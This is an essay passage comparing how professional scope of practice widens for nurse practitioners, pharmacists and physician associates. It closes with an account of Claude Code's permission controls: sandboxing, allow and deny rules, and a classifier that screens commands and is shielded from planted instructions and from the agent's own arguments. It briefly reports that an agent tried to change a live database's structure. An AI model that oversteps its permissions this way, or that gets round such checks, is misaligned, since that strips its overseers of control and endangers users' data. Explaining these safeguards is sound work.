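All this could be sensible learning. If nobody knows whether pharmacists can safely treat influenza, it makes sense to start with something less risky and use the results to decide what to allow next. A state that waited for certainty would never get the evidence it needed. Small steps also limit the damage from a mistake, whereas granting everything at once might harm many patients before the state noticed. On this reading, a safe record and other people's precedents both provide evidence, and workplace assimilation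 serves as training.

The reading is right in some cases, but the size of the steps can't show which. An expansion counts as learning only if bad results could have stopped the next step. That requires someone to look for bad results and report them to a person who can still refuse. In erosion, nobody entitled to decide ever considers the next step, so bad results can't stop it. If a legislature knowingly votes for an expansion but has no way to find out whether the last one did harm, the expansion is neither erosion nor learning.

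Under California's AB 890, poor performance can stop an individual nurse practitioner from gaining more authority, but it doesn't automatically stop the policy from expanding. A nurse practitioner with a poor record can lose her good standing and so fail to qualify for an independent office. But if the first class of independent nurse practitioners had done badly as a group, the second class would still have opened in January 2026 unless the legislature had passed a new law to prevent it. New York's law, by contrast, has an expiry date that makes legislators return to the question, although they could still renew the law without looking at any evidence.

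The person deciding may also not hear about bad results. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may hold information that would help his superior investigate, but sharing it makes her more likely to choose for herself. He will share it only if he expects to do at least as well from her choice as from his own attempt. If he has a 90% chance of finding his favourite option himself (*e* = 0.9), her choice must give him at least 90% of that option's benefit. Practitioners whose independence depends on a clean record have a similar reason not to report their own near misses.

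The shuttle engineers, by contrast, had examined the damaged seals carefully, but they reinterpreted each bad result as acceptable. It helps to decide what would count as failure, such as how many missed diagnoses would end a trial, before anyone has a reason to explain bad results away.

Good results also have to influence whether authority expands. Washington's court showed that it could stop an expansion when it closed the technicians' programme, but the outside evaluation of their work ended at the same time, so the court never learned whether the programme worked.

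## Did wider authority make services worse?

Researchers know far more about how well nurse practitioners and pharmacists perform than about how well Washington's legal technicians did. In primary care, patients of nurse practitioners have generally done about as well as patients of physicians. In emergency departments, the best study found that nurse practitioners' care cost more and led to more avoidable hospital stays than physicians' care. There is good evidence on how well pharmacists treat high blood pressure, but little on how often they miss a serious illness behind a minor complaint.

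### Trials in primary care

In a randomised trial, chance decides who sees a nurse and who sees a doctor, so neither group should start out healthier. Mundinger, Kane and Lenz (2000) ran the best-known American trial, in New York. They recruited 1,316 people who had visited an emergency department or urgent care centre, and assigned each to a nurse practitioner or a physician for later primary care. Medical Economics described the nurse practitioners as working in an independent practice, with hospital privileges and the power to prescribe.

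After six months, patients with diabetes or asthma had done about equally well whether they saw a nurse practitioner or a physician. Among patients with high blood pressure, those who saw a nurse practitioner had slightly lower diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings). Both groups used similar amounts of health care over the first year. Satisfaction differed on only one of four ratings, where physicians scored 4.2 out of 5 and nurse practitioners 4.1.

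The trial had serious weaknesses. *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care* (Horrocks and colleagues, 2002) reports that it involved only seven nurse practitioners and 17 physicians, so a few unusually good or bad clinicians could have changed the result. The American Medical Association called the patients a "narrow population" because most were healthy, middle-aged Hispanic women, California Healthline reported. FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000) quotes an editorial by the internist Harold Sox, who found the evidence that the two professions were interchangeable "far from convincing". New York still required nurse practitioners to have a written agreement with a physician, so the trial did not test full practice authority.

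*Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018) combined this trial with 17 others, mostly from Europe and Canada. About 6.3 of every 1,000 patients died under doctor-led care, and an estimated 4.8 under nurse-led care. The plausible range runs from 43% fewer deaths with nurses to 3% more, so the reviewers had low confidence that nurses made any difference. They were more confident that nurses' patients had slightly lower blood pressure, longer consultations and slightly higher satisfaction.

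In many of these trials, nurses could ask a doctor for help. In a Dutch diabetes trial, nurses consulted a doctor a median of 1.4 times per patient, for about a minute. In a Spanish trial, they handled 86% of consultations without referring the patient to a doctor. *The impact of physician–nurse task shifting in primary care* (Martínez-González, Tandjung and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 12 trials with 22,617 patients and found that the nurses mostly followed structured protocols. These trials are therefore good evidence that nurses can do delegated work well, but weaker evidence about what happens when no doctor is involved.

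Hospital studies have had similar results. *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (Butler, Kirwan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 studies with 28,041 participants and concluded that replacing doctors with nurses probably makes little or no difference to deaths. Some of the nurses worked independently and others under supervision, and the review found no difference in results between levels of responsibility. Its confidence in the evidence was only low to moderate.

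### The emergency department study

*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studies nurse practitioners at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) under a 2016 rule that let them work without supervision. It covers 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

Nurse practitioners saw healthier patients than physicians did, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Within 30 days, 0.8% of nurse practitioners' patients and 1.4% of physicians' patients had a preventable hospitalisation, meaning a hospital stay that good earlier care might have avoided.

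Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using the staff rota. Hospitals usually set it months ahead, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty on a given day has little to do with who falls ill that day. A patient who arrives when more of them are working is more likely to see one. Comparing similar days at the same hospital is therefore much like running a randomised trial. Patients' ages, illnesses and vital signs barely varied with the number of nurse practitioners on duty, which supports this reasoning.

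On this fairer comparison, nurse practitioners did worse. Their patients' visits lasted 11% (about 18 minutes) longer and cost 7% ($66) more. The rate of preventable hospitalisations was 0.25 percentage points higher, a difference equal to 20% of the average rate. Chan and Chen found no clear difference in deaths within 30 days, but they could not rule out an increase of up to 0.11 percentage points, almost a tenth of the average death rate.

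Nurse practitioners earned about half as much as physicians, but the savings on pay did not cover the extra spending. Chan and Chen estimate that having nurse practitioners treat a quarter of all emergency cases would cost the department a net $129 million a year.

However, the two professions overlapped a great deal, so a licence is only a rough guide to how well someone does this work. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. Within each profession, the difference in spending between practitioners at the 25th and 75th percentiles was about three times the average difference between the professions.

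The American Medical Association, which campaigns against independent practice, publicised the results in *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. But the study cannot show that ending supervision caused the gap, because all its data date from after supervision ended. Supervised nurse practitioners might have done just as badly. A legislature deciding whether to keep a supervision rule needs to know how the same nurse practitioners perform with and without supervision.

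### What happened when states changed the law

Benjamin McMichael, the law professor who helped compile the dates of states' nurse practitioner laws, studied the effect of changing those laws in *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare* (2026). He used records of adult hospital stays in more than 20 states from 2010 to 2019 to count admissions for seven conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma, that timely care outside hospital can often keep under control. He then compared how admission rates changed in states that granted full practice authority with how they changed elsewhere.

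Admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure fell after states granted full practice authority. The effects on admissions for asthma and chronic lung disease were weaker. Admissions for heart failure may have risen, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

People who still went to hospital with diabetes or high blood pressure stayed longer on average, as McMichael had expected. If better access to care keeps the 20 least sick of 100 patients out of hospital, the 80 who still go will be sicker on average. Longer stays alone could also mean that poor care had let patients get worse, but McMichael's explanation better fits the combination of fewer admissions and longer stays.

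The National Council of State Boards of Nursing paid for the study, and McMichael favours full practice authority. Other research supports the same conclusion, although much of it is also his. *Supply-Side Health Policy* (McMichael, 2023) found that relaxing nurse practitioner laws led to 12 fewer healthcare-preventable deaths per 100,000 people. *The effects of nurse practitioner scope of practice laws on diabetic health care costs* (Wallace, Bhai and Hughes, 2025) found that full practice authority cut the cost of diabetics' care by about 20% in urban areas. Chan and Chen describe the wider research on these laws as "somewhat mixed", and cite one study that found little effect on patients' access to care.

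If full practice authority helps patients, it probably does so by letting more people see a clinician. In *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, McMichael (2025) found little evidence that nurse practitioners treat patients differently once a state relaxes its rules.

### Why the results disagree

Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners caused more preventable hospitalisations than physicians, while McMichael found that giving nurse practitioners more authority led to fewer. Both could be right, because Chan and Chen studied what happens to patients who see a nurse practitioner instead of a physician, and McMichael studied the whole population, including people who would otherwise have seen nobody.

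Suppose a county has 1,000 people with diabetes. At first, 700 see a physician and 300 get no regular care. Each year, 2% of the physicians' patients and 6% of those without care have an avoidable hospital stay. The rate for nurse practitioners' patients is 2.4%, a fifth higher than the physicians' rate, in line with Chan and Chen's result. These rates are invented to show how the two findings fit together.

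| | Before the law | 150 people without care see a nurse practitioner | 300 people switch from a physician to a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a physician (2%) | 700 | 700 | 400 |
| See a nurse practitioner (2.4%) | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| See nobody (6%) | 300 | 150 | 300 |
| Avoidable hospital stays | 32 | 26.6 | 33.2 |

The law reduces avoidable stays if it brings care to people who had none, even though nurse practitioners do slightly worse than physicians, but it increases them if it only moves patients from physicians to nurse practitioners. With these numbers, each person who gains care offsets the added stays from nine who switch. The case for full practice authority is therefore strongest where many people have no physician.

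Supervision may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Chan and Chen discuss a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang of primary care in the same Veterans Affairs system, which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than physicians. Its data end in February 2017, so physicians supervised most of the care it covers. But primary care is usually simpler than emergency care, so we can't tell whether supervision or easier cases explain the difference in results.

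In Chan and Chen's study, the extra cost of seeing a nurse practitioner rose from 7% for patients in the second-lowest of four complexity groups to 12% in the highest, and reached 25% for patients with the most severe diagnoses. Yet preventable hospitalisations rose mainly among less complex patients. Among patients with the most severe diagnoses, those seen by nurse practitioners had fewer preventable hospitalisations, perhaps because nurse practitioners admitted many more of them straight away. The study therefore supports giving nurse practitioners simpler cases to save money, but it doesn't show that simpler cases are safer with them.

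### Pharmacists: blood pressure and minor illness

Pharmacists do well at treating high blood pressure in trials. Tsuyuki, Houle and colleagues (2015) ran a trial called RxACTION with 248 patients in Alberta, Canada, where pharmacists with an additional authorisation can prescribe independently. Some patients received usual care, while others saw a pharmacist who could prescribe for them and followed up regularly. After six months, systolic pressure (the higher reading) had fallen by 18.3 points among the pharmacists' patients and 11.8 among those receiving usual care.

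Victor, Lynch and colleagues (2018) found a larger effect in *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops*. They recruited 319 Black men with high blood pressure from 52 barbershops in the Los Angeles area. In some shops, pharmacists met the customers and prescribed drugs under agreements with the men's doctors. In the others, barbers encouraged customers to see a doctor and live more healthily. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 27 points in the pharmacist group, compared with 9 points in the other group.

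In both trials, the pharmacists' patients got more attention than the comparison group, so the results show that adding a pharmacist who can prescribe helps patients, but don't show that a pharmacist could replace a physician. High blood pressure is also unusually easy to check, because a cuff shows whether the treatment is working.

Minor illnesses are harder to assess because the pharmacist has to decide whether the illness is minor. *Are pharmacy-based minor ailment schemes a substitute for other service providers?* (Paudyal, Watson and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 31 evaluations of these schemes. Between 68% and 94% of patients said their symptoms had cleared up, and between 2.4% and 23.4% later saw a general practitioner.

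These figures are weak evidence about missed diagnoses. A patient may return because a cold dragged on, and a patient whose cough was caused by lung cancer may feel better for a while and not return for months. To find the rate of missed diagnoses, researchers would need to link pharmacy records to later hospital and cancer records, then compare those patients with similar people who had first seen a doctor. They would also need many patients, because serious errors are rare.

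### Did the evidence come before the law?

Some evidence usually existed before authority was widened, but it often concerned an earlier step. When Idaho recognised diagnosis and treatment as part of some nurses' work in 1971, only one of the 18 trials in Laurant and colleagues' review had appeared, in 1967. Two Canadian trials followed in 1973 and 1978, and the next in the review dates from 1998. By then, eight states and the District of Columbia had granted full practice authority. The New York trial had finished in October 1997, according to Keegan's *Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners*, but its results did not appear until 2000.

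The sixteen states that granted full practice authority in the 2010s had more trials to draw on. An earlier version of the Cochrane review, *Substitution of doctors by nurses in primary care* (2005), had warned that findings of no difference "should be viewed with caution", because only one study was large enough to test whether care was equivalent. Most of the later trials also came from abroad, and many let nurses ask a doctor for advice. They supported letting nurses do the work with a doctor available, which American states had already allowed, but provided much less evidence about letting them work without one.

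The Veterans Affairs rule took effect almost six years before Chan and Chen published their first results. They could not have done the same study before the rule, because the department's nurse practitioners had not yet worked without required supervision. McMichael's method also works only after some states have changed their laws. A state that plans ahead can still get direct evidence before changing the law for everyone, for example by running a pilot project.

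The pandemic waivers offered another chance to study independent practice directly. *State responses to COVID-19* (Poghosyan, Pulcini and colleagues, 2022) argued for making nurse practitioners' wider authority permanent, but most of the research it cited on quality and cost predated the waivers. One of those earlier studies found that Medicare patients of nurse practitioners cost about 7% less in hospital and 26% less outside it. Chan and Chen warn that such savings may arise because nurse practitioners see healthier patients. In their own data, nurse practitioners' patients appeared to cost 10% less even after adjusting for every recorded difference between patients, but 7% more when Chan and Chen used the rota to make the comparison.

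Evidence about pharmacists' agreements predates the first state law, which Washington passed in 1979. According to Cernasev and colleagues, a one-year evaluation of the Indian Health Service's 1973 agreement found that physicians considered the care satisfactory and that patients accepted it well. The evaluation examined the same step Washington later took, but physicians' opinions are a weak substitute for measuring patients' health.

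The timing of the evidence was less reassuring for independent prescribing. Alberta let pharmacists prescribe in 2007, eight years before the results of RxACTION. The barbershop trial appeared in 2018, a year before Idaho dropped its list of drugs, but the trial's pharmacists worked under agreements with doctors and treated a single condition. It did not test whether pharmacists could decide on their own which patients to treat and which to send to a doctor, as Idaho's new law allowed.

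## Which review bodies slowed the expansion, and which made it legitimate?

Some states study a proposed change in scope of practice before legislators vote on it, and courts, competition authorities and expert committees have examined such changes too. A review makes an expansion more legitimate if it gives good evidence to the people entitled to decide while they can still refuse. But it can also delay the change for years or give a rival profession another chance to block it.

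In a sunrise review, a state agency studies a proposal and advises the legislature. Nebraska calls its version the "407" process, after the 1985 bill that created it. California can suspend its scope-of-practice law for a pilot project and record what happens to patients. Courts decide what existing law allows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national competition law, advises states on their rules and can bring cases against licensing boards. Foundations and governments also commission expert reports, such as the Institute of Medicine's 2010 report on nursing and Gillian Leng's 2025 review of physician associates in England.

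| Body | Who starts it | Evidence | Does the finding bind? | Time taken | Can authority be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington sunrise review | A profession, through a legislative committee chair | Written application, agency research, public comments | No | Almost 19 months for pharmacists | Only by a new law |
| Nebraska 407 process | A profession or other interested group | Evidence on need, safety, training and discipline | No; three bodies each give advice | About a year | Only by a new law |
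| California pilot project | A clinic, school or public agency | Results from real patients | The waiver covers participants only | Six years from first patients to law in Project 171 | Yes, the state can end the waiver |
| State court | Someone with a legal dispute | The wording and history of the law | Yes | Often years | The legislature can rewrite the law |
| FTC advice | Usually a legislator who asks for it | Research on competition and safety | No | Usually weeks | The advice grants none |
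| FTC enforcement | The FTC | Proof of harm to competition | Yes, subject to appeal | Almost five years in the dental case | It can stop a board's actions but grants no scope |
| Expert committee | A foundation or government | Published research and testimony | No | About two years for the nursing report | The report grants none |
| Leng Review | The health secretary | Research, surveys and interviews | No, but the government accepted it | Eight months | Yes, employers can narrow the role |

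### Washington's review of pharmacist prescribing

Washington has had a sunrise process for health occupations since 1983, according to the Institute for Justice's *Washington Consistently Produces Rigorous Sunrise Reports Under Its Strong Sunrise Law*. In the statute, the legislature declares that people should be free to enter a health profession unless there is an "overwhelming need" to protect the public. That principle suits proposals to license a new occupation, which risk creating a needless barrier, but a profession seeking to widen its existing scope is asking the state to remove a barrier.

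According to the Washington State Department of Health's *Sunrise Reviews*, a group that wants a change works with legislators on a draft bill, then writes an application arguing that the bill meets the legal criteria. A committee chair sends both to the department by 1 June. The department tries to report before the next legislative session, but it can take longer.

The pharmacists' review began with a 2024 bill under which the state's pharmacy commission would list the drugs that pharmacists could prescribe without an agreement (Washington State House of Representatives Office of Program Research, *Bill Analysis HB 2116*, 2024). The plan was much like Idaho's in 2017. On 30 May 2024 the chair of the Washington State Senate Health & Long Term Care Committee (2024) asked the department to assess the plan, and the state pharmacy association submitted its application on 1 June.

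The application made a good case that patients needed more care. It cited federal figures showing that 2.6 million Washington residents lived in areas short of primary care and that the state needed another 499 practitioners. The Washington State Pharmacy Association also cited a study in which care from a pharmacist cost $505 less than care in an emergency department and $96 less than care in a primary care clinic.

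The safety evidence was thinner. The association cited an "exceptionally low number of incidents" reported to the commission over 45 years. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2302* (2026) later stated that the commission had no record of patient harm from pharmacists' prescribing or diagnosing under agreements. Both statements could be true, since an incident need not harm anyone, but they depend on mistakes being reported. Pharmacists also built this record under guidelines that another prescriber had approved, and they wanted to remove that safeguard.

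In *Share Your Opposition to Expanded Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority* (2025), the Washington State Medical Association objected that the bill would let a commission set a profession's scope of practice, and said it knew of no precedent in the state for delegating so much of the legislature's power. The department collected written comments and held a public meeting in May 2025.

The department sent its report to the legislature on 19 December 2025, almost 19 months after the request and too late for that year's session. The drugstores' association says the bill that followed was based on the report's recommendations (NACDS, 2026). The association had made the bill a priority, so it had reason to claim official support, but its account suggests that the department favoured independent prescribing in some form.

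The 2026 proposal dropped the commission's list. It would have let pharmacists diagnose and prescribe according to their own education, training and experience, without an agreement. That change addressed the objection about delegating power to a commission, but it would have given individual pharmacists more discretion than the 2024 bill. According to NACDS, a Senate committee then added a list of conditions pharmacists could treat, along with education and experience requirements.

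The bill passed the Senate 38–11 on 17 February 2026. It reached a House committee two days later and missed the committee's 25 February deadline, according to the Pharmacy Quality Assurance Commission's *Weekly Legislative Review Agenda* (2026). The House version had already failed without a hearing.

The review delayed the change and probably helped reshape it, but did not get it passed. It may not have caused all of the delay, since the 2024 bill could have failed anyway. But Kansas's governor signed a similar standard into law in April 2026, while Washington's pharmacists still needed agreements after almost two years of study and debate.

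In January 2025, Washington's Department of Health recommended against letting naturopaths, who practise a form of alternative medicine, prescribe controlled drugs, according to WSMA's *Department of Health Rejects Naturopath Scope of Practice Expansion Proposal* (2025). A bill on naturopaths' scope of practice later stalled in a House committee. The legislature passed neither this proposal nor the one the department had apparently supported.

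These two cases can't show how often legislatures follow such advice. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing requirements, studied nearly 500 sunrise reports from several states and found that reviewers recommended licensing in only about a fifth of them. But most of the reports covered proposals to license new occupations. A reviewer who is sceptical of new licences might, for the same reason, welcome a proposal to loosen an old restriction.

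### Nebraska's three opinions

Nebraska asks three bodies for advice on proposals to change a profession's scope of practice. A temporary technical committee studies the proposal first, followed by the State Board of Health and the state's public health director. They consider whether the current scope serves the public badly, whether the change would create a significant new danger, and whether practitioners have enough training. They also consider whether the state could detect and deal with incompetent practice after the change.

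Each body makes its own recommendation, and the legislature can ignore all three. This arrangement exposes disagreement, but it can also give both sides an official opinion to quote.

Nebraska's nurse practitioners went through the review process in 2013, seeking to end their mandatory agreements with physicians. The legislature passed their bill in 2014, but the governor vetoed it. His successor signed a new version in 2015, which required 2,000 hours of supervised practice before independence. The veto therefore delayed the change after the review was over.

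### California's pilot on abortion care

California has run what it now calls Health Workforce Pilot Projects since the 1970s. A sponsor, such as a clinic or university, applies to the state health workforce agency to train people for work their licences don't cover. If the agency approves, it waives the relevant law for the people and sites in the project. The sponsor must then collect data on how the trainees perform.

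Project 171 tested whether nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and physician assistants could safely perform first-trimester aspiration abortions, which remove a pregnancy by suction. These clinicians could already provide abortion pills in California, but the law reserved aspiration for physicians. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, ran the project, and newly trained clinicians began treating patients in 2007.

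Weitz, Taylor and colleagues (2013) published the results in the *American Journal of Public Health*. The study covered 11,487 abortions at 22 clinics. Physicians performed 5,812 of them and the other clinicians performed 5,675. Complications followed 0.9% of the physicians' procedures and 1.8% of the other clinicians'. Six of the 152 complications were major, and the rest were minor.

The new clinicians' complication rate was twice the physicians', but the researchers concluded that the new clinicians' care was not meaningfully worse. This was a non-inferiority study, which tests whether one treatment could be worse than another by more than a stated margin. The researchers had set the margin in advance at two percentage points. The difference they found was about 0.9 points, or nine extra complications per 1,000 procedures, and the top of its plausible range was about 1.3 points.

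The conclusion depends heavily on that margin. Physicians did better than the researchers had expected, so a two-point margin would have allowed a rate of 2.9%, more than three times the physicians' rate. A reader who cares most about relative risk could reasonably find that too generous. But the absolute risk was low for both groups, and the study compared newly trained clinicians with physicians who had more experience with the procedure. Patients were not randomly assigned, although adjusting for differences between them barely changed the result.

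The legislature had these results when it passed Assembly Bill 154 in 2013. From January 2014, nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and physician assistants could perform the procedure if they completed the required training and followed agreed protocols. The pilot legitimized and shaped the expansion by testing the exact task with the kinds of clinicians who would later perform it.

It also allowed the state to refuse. If many patients had suffered serious injuries, the agency could have ended the waiver, and the general rule would still have applied everywhere else. Political support also mattered. California's legislators were largely sympathetic to wider access to abortion, and the same data would probably not have persuaded a legislature that opposed it.

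A pilot like this works best when harm appears soon and isn't extremely rare. Suppose pharmacists miss a serious illness in two of every 1,000 consultations and physicians miss one in one of every 1,000. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a state would need about 23,500 patients in each group. Project 171 had fewer than 6,000 in each and still took four years to collect its results.

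### Missouri's nurses go to court

Two nurses at family planning clinics in rural Missouri examined patients, tested them for infections and gave out contraceptives under written orders and protocols from physicians. The state's medical board threatened to seek the nurses' prosecution for practising medicine without a licence, and to act against the physicians for helping them. The nurses and physicians asked a court to declare the work lawful. They lost at trial, but the Missouri Supreme Court unanimously ruled for them in *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983).

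The court looked mainly at a 1975 change to the nursing law, in which the legislature removed a requirement that physicians directly supervise nurses and described nursing with an open-ended list of activities. The judges took this to mean that legislators wanted nurses' role to grow. They found that the clinic's work fell within that role, but declined to draw a general line between nursing and medicine.

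*Sermchief* approved an expansion that had already happened in the clinics. It also overturned a trial court ruling that might have led nurses across Missouri to stop doing similar work. A court can do this faster than a long campaign for legislation can, and the losing side must obey. But judges decide what a law means without testing whether patients do as well with a nurse as with a doctor.

The ruling also did not make nurse practitioners independent. The nurses had won the right to do delegated work, but they had not proved that they could do it alone. In 1993 Missouri's legislature set rules for written collaboration agreements with physicians, and the state still doesn't grant full practice authority.

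### Competition law and the dentists' board

The FTC usually writes to a state about scope of practice when a legislator asks for its view. Its staff set out their general position in *Policy Perspectives* (2014), a paper on advanced practice nurses. They argued that requiring physicians to supervise these nurses can raise prices and reduce access to care, and that it gives physicians some control over their competitors. They advised legislators to keep a restriction only if it addressed a real safety problem, and to look for a narrower rule that would address the same problem.

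It is hard to tell how much FTC staff's advice influences legislation. In 2013, they supported a Connecticut bill to end the requirement that nurse practitioners have agreements with physicians. A 2014 state law ended the requirement for nurse practitioners who had completed three years and 2,000 hours of collaborative practice. But Connecticut's health department had also reviewed the proposal, and nurses had campaigned for it, so the law can't be credited to the FTC alone. The advice probably matters most because it gives legislators a reason besides nurses' interests to support a change.

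The FTC has more power when a licensing board itself restricts competition. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained about cheap teeth-whitening services, the board sent at least 47 letters from 2006 telling people to stop, and many did. State law did not say that whitening counted as dentistry, and the board had not made a formal rule that other state officials could review.

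The FTC brought a case against North Carolina's dental board in 2010, and the board argued that it was exempt from competition law because it was part of the state. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not work in the same market. The Court added that the "mere potential for state supervision is not an adequate substitute".

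A state official who has formal authority to overrule the board but never reads its decisions would not satisfy this test. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the board was plainly a state agency and that the Court had given states little guidance on how many practising members would be too many.

The decision reversed one board's attempt to keep a task for its own profession, but it did not widen anyone's licence. State legislatures can still restrict competition by law, and professional associations can still lobby them to do so. The ruling is of little direct help to nurse practitioners, because most fights over their independence take place in legislatures.

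### The Institute of Medicine's report

In October 2010 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, published *The Future of Nursing*. Its 18-member committee recommended that nurses practise "to the full extent of their education and training". It asked states to remove restrictions that served no safety purpose and the FTC to look for rules that harmed competition. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for the work and then helped run a national campaign for the recommendations.

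Many more states granted full practice authority in the 2010s than in the decade before, but the report may account for only part of the increase. Colorado made its change three months before the report appeared, and the 2010 health insurance reforms gave states another reason to want more clinicians by promising coverage to millions of people.

The report probably helped most by making the change easier to defend. Legislators could cite a national committee instead of the nurses' association, and the Department of Veterans Affairs cited the report when it proposed a rule on nurses' authority. But the committee relied largely on existing research, including trials in which nurses could still ask doctors for help, so its endorsement did not fill the gap in evidence about nurses working without that help.

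### England narrows the physician associate's role

Physician associates in England usually have a science degree and two years of further training. They see patients under a doctor's supervision and cannot prescribe. By 2025 the National Health Service (NHS) had about 3,500 of them, and it had planned for 10,000 by the late 2030s. No law defined the limits of their work, so hospitals and general practices largely decided what associates could do.

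Public concern grew after a 30-year-old woman died in 2022. A physician associate at her general practice had seen her twice and missed a blood clot, and her family said she had believed she was seeing a doctor. In November 2024, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, asked Gillian Leng, a public health doctor, to review the physician associate role.

*The Leng Review*, published in July 2025, found too little good research to show whether the physician associate role was safe or unsafe overall. Leng rejected both abolishing the role and leaving it unchanged, and made 18 recommendations. Her main restriction was that physician associates should see undiagnosed patients only under clear national protocols, because an ordinary symptom can hide a serious illness. She also recommended that new associates spend two years in hospitals before moving to general practice.

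Leng recommended renaming them "physician assistants", giving each one a named supervising doctor, and using uniforms and badges to help patients tell them from doctors. She also wanted experienced assistants to be able to move into an advanced role, so not all of her recommendations narrowed the role.

Streeting accepted all the recommendations on the day the report appeared, and NHS England told employers to start using the new title and to limit which patients associates saw. Other parts took longer, including changing the legal title, which required legislation, so the professional regulator had to keep using the old one. The associates' union, United Medical Associate Professionals, began a legal challenge, arguing that the evidence did not justify the restrictions. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, complained that the review had not gone far enough.

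This partial reversal happened much faster than most expansions. The associates had no independent licence to defend, and one government could instruct most of their employers. There were also few of them, as with Washington's legal technicians. American nurse practitioners are harder to restrict because their authority comes from dozens of separate state laws.

The case also shows that the outcome can depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Leng had weak evidence in both directions and chose caution for undiagnosed patients. Employers had earlier faced the same uncertainty and let many associates see such patients anyway. No national body had first decided that this was safe, so that part of the expansion looks like erosion. Leng's review brought the question to someone with the authority to answer it, but only years after the practice had begun.

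### Capture and ratification

Critics of these reviews complain either that established professions capture the reviewers and use them to keep competitors out, or that the reviewers merely approve whatever practitioners are already doing.

The evidence for capture is strongest where members of a profession make the decision themselves, as North Carolina's dentists did. It is weaker for Washington's sunrise review. A state department conducted that review, and physicians could influence it only by giving evidence and comments, like everyone else. The pharmacists' bill failed later, in the legislature. WSMA (2026) listed the defeat of the scope bills it opposed among the session's successes, but the pharmacist bill had reached the House less than a week before a deadline, so either lobbying or lack of time could have stopped it.

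The professions seeking more authority are interested parties too. The main sponsors of the Washington bill in both chambers were pharmacists. The Institute for Justice links industry insiders to 61% of the cases it counted in Washington's sunrise reports. But insiders who want a new licence are usually trying to keep others out, while the pharmacists wanted to take on work that physicians controlled. A reviewer therefore has to be independent of the applicants as well as their opponents.

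In Washington and Missouri, the more convincing charge is that reviewers ratified what practitioners were already doing. The Washington State Pharmacy Association (2024) told the health department that the range of pharmacists' prescribing was already "as diverse as medical practice itself". It argued that pharmacists in clinics worked under agreements so broad that they effectively followed the standard it was requesting. The request was still more than a formality, because pharmacists without a willing prescriber would have gained the most. In *Sermchief*, the Missouri case, the nurses were doing the disputed work before any court considered it.

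Ratifying an existing practice can still be useful because it puts a decision on record, lets the state add training requirements, and makes someone answerable for the result. But refusing is harder by then, and the reviewer may have only complaint records as evidence. Reviewers do sometimes refuse, as the department's advice against the naturopaths' proposal and Leng's restrictions show. Project 171 avoided these problems by collecting its evidence before the procedure became routine for the new clinicians.

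In Washington, the pharmacists' sponsors want to pass a bill in 2027, and the medical association plans to work with the bill's supporters on a compromise first. The two professions with the most at stake may therefore settle many of the terms themselves, even though a state department has spent almost 19 months studying the question.

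## How do permissions for AI agents work, and how far have they widened?

Washington's pharmacists have to wait for a legislature to widen their authority, but a programmer can widen a coding agent's authority with one click in the middle of a job. The company that makes the agent can also do it for most users at once by changing a default setting. The most detailed figures on how often agents are given more authority come from Anthropic and describe its own product, Claude Code, so the company has an interest in how they look.

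### Following one command

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to delete old test records from a database. The agent writes a short Python program and tries to run it with the command "python cleanup.py".

The program's access depends first on credentials, which are the passwords, keys and login tokens that computers accept as proof of who is asking. The program normally runs under the programmer's account, so it can use any credentials stored there. If these include the password for the company's live database, a mistake in the program could delete customers' records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents inside the company, including one in which an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

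A sandbox limits what the program can reach once it starts. The operating system lets it write only to certain folders, and it has no network access by default. A sandboxed cleanup.py could not contact a database on another computer, but it could still delete the project it was working on. The agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, unless the user turns this option off. An allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt.

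Before running a command, Claude Code checks it against the user's stored rules. Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of rules. A deny rule blocks a matching command in every mode, an ask rule normally makes Claude Code ask the user, and an allow rule approves the command in advance. If no rule matches, the permission mode determines what happens. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission.

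In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most files inside the project without a check, partly because programmers can review and undo edits there. Most other commands, including cleanup.py, go to the classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each one. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic's engineers also hide the contents of files and web pages from it, because an attacker could plant instructions there.

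The classifier has to judge whether the programmer authorised this particular action. A request to delete old test records, for example, doesn't authorise deleting live ones. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer for approval.

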